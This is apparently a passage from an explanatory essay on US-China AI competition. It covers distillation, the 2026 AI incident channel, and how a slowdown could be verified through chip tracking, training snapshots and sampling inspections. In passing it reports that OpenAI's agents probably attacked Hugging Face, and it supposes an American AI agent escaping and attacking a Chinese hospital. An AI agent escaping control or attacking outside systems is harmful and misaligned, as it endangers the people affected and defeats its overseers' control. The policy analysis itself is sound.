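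The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has tried to measure the effect. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should by itself put them about 13 months ahead. The Institute estimates that distillation cuts that lead by about 6.5 months. Chinese companies can catch up by learning from American models, but to overtake they would have to advance without them. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have fewer new models to learn from and would slow down too. A ChinaTalk article concludes that limits on computing power or on automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it, and that if companies merely held back finished models for longer, the true gap might widen.

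Qian's question then has an answer for each slowdown. As long as China doesn't speed up, a month's pause shortens the lead by at most a month. If a government wanted to slow down by three months and thought its estimate of the lead might be wrong by two months, a lead of five months would be enough, and the United States probably has more than that now. The government could write the five-month figure into law before anyone started to slow down.

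The reply depends on its estimates, and there is little evidence about distillation. Anthropic says that its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, though it expects distillers to find ways round them. If the defences last, the American lead should grow. But Chinese progress would then depend less on American progress, so each month of American delay would reduce the lead by more. Amodei's aims of slowing down and cutting China off therefore partly conflict.

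An estimate of the lead may not reduce the anxiety either. In September Trump told reporters that America was ahead by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. That is a longer lead than Amodei claims. As Qian would expect, Trump gave it as a reason to keep going, and said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

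A rival's fear of catastrophe, as well as a lead, could make a slowdown safe. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model of the race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of its four outcomes, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to catch up, which is what Amodei fears. In the model, the follower stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. If that is right, Washington may gain more by showing Beijing what went wrong at OpenAI than by tightening chip controls again. The newspaper says Amodei wrote three paragraphs about chips and one sentence about sharing incident data with Beijing.

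### What have Washington and Beijing agreed?

The two governments already had a forum where they could share such data. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, both said they would start talks on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the talks. China's commerce ministry said in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* that they had held one session by late September.

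ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the two governments published almost the same text when Xi visited Washington that month. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" about risks and benefits and a "communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese government announced an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general, so the two texts probably mean the same thing. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the American term. China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

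Neither government defined an incident. The White House also gave no starting date for the channel and did not explain what each side would tell the other, as the Greek site InfoCom pointed out. In *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, an adviser on China and technology, told VOA that both countries would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. He thought an AI agent that broke into computers in the other country might qualify. Without rules for company reporting, a government might not learn of an incident in time to report it. OpenAI itself took more than a week to discover that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face.

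Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and their governments' accounts differ more this time. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, reports Xi's view that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. It doesn't mention a new AI agreement, or whether the next round of talks, due that month, had taken place.

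The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not explain what these would be, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in any military decisions made by AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks contains this promise. Trump also repeated his slogan about the race at the same press conference, this time as "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*).

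An incident channel could still be valuable. If an American AI agent escaped and attacked a Chinese hospital, a quick message might persuade Beijing that the attack was an accident. But these agreements don't limit how fast either country develops AI, or help either find out whether the other has a crash programme.

### What would a limit have to measure?

States can usually limit only what they can check. The New Indian Express gives the example of the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground, because nobody could reliably detect underground tests from far away. Amodei compares an international speed limit on AI self-improvement to SALT, the 1970s agreements that limited American and Soviet missiles. Unlike missiles, which satellites could count, self-improvement can't be observed by satellite.

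To enforce a waiting period, inspectors would have to know when each model finished training and everything the company used it for afterwards. They could learn this only from inside the company, with something like the staff access that Amodei has promised independent evaluators. American law could require American companies to give that access. Under an agreement with China, Beijing and Washington would each have to let inspectors they trusted even less than such evaluators into their own countries' companies.

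Another approach is to measure how good the models are. OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested it as a measure for pacing, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. A base model has finished only pre-training, the first stage of training. Perplexity is easy to compute and doesn't reach a maximum as test scores do. However, Qian cites an estimate that pre-training's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing fell from 67% in early 2024 to a projected 7% by late 2026, while the share of later training rose from about 5% to 55%. Perplexity could therefore stay level while the finished models got much better.

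Dodge and Hochberg think that applying arms control to AI is a mistake, because arms control works by counting weapons and capping their number, and AI isn't a class of weapons. A model can switch from writing legal briefs to writing fraudulent emails without any change that inspectors could see in an inventory. Countries compete for computing time, model weights, engineers and electricity, and Dodge and Hochberg argue that no inspector can cap any of these.

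They are right about weights, which fit on a few disks, and about engineers. Computing hardware is different, because training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, and very few factories can make them.

In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit described how inspectors might verify an AI model's training. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. The developer would keep records of how it trained the model, and inspectors could check that the recorded training would produce those snapshots. Governments would also track chips from the factory, so that nobody could secretly collect a large number.

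Inspectors wouldn't have to check every chip. Suppose that a country has registered a million chips and secretly uses 5% of them for a forbidden training run. Inspectors who check 100 chips at random will find at least one of the guilty ones with a probability of:

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994

If the run used only 0.5% of the chips, the probability of detection would fall to about 39%, so inspectors would have to check more chips. But they would find nothing if the country used chips it had never registered, so smuggling and secret factories matter more than the number of inspections. Chips bought before tracking began are also a problem.

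Changes in how companies train AI make the inspectors' job harder. Later training now uses most of the computing power, and in much of it a model attempts tasks over and over, which looks more like serving customers than the long training runs Shavit had in mind. More efficient training methods would also weaken the limit. Suppose inspectors could reliably find any secret site with more than 50,000 chips, but the number of chips needed to train an equally capable model fell by two-thirds each year. After two years, a site with about 5,600 chips could do what had once taken 50,000, and the inspectors would probably miss it.
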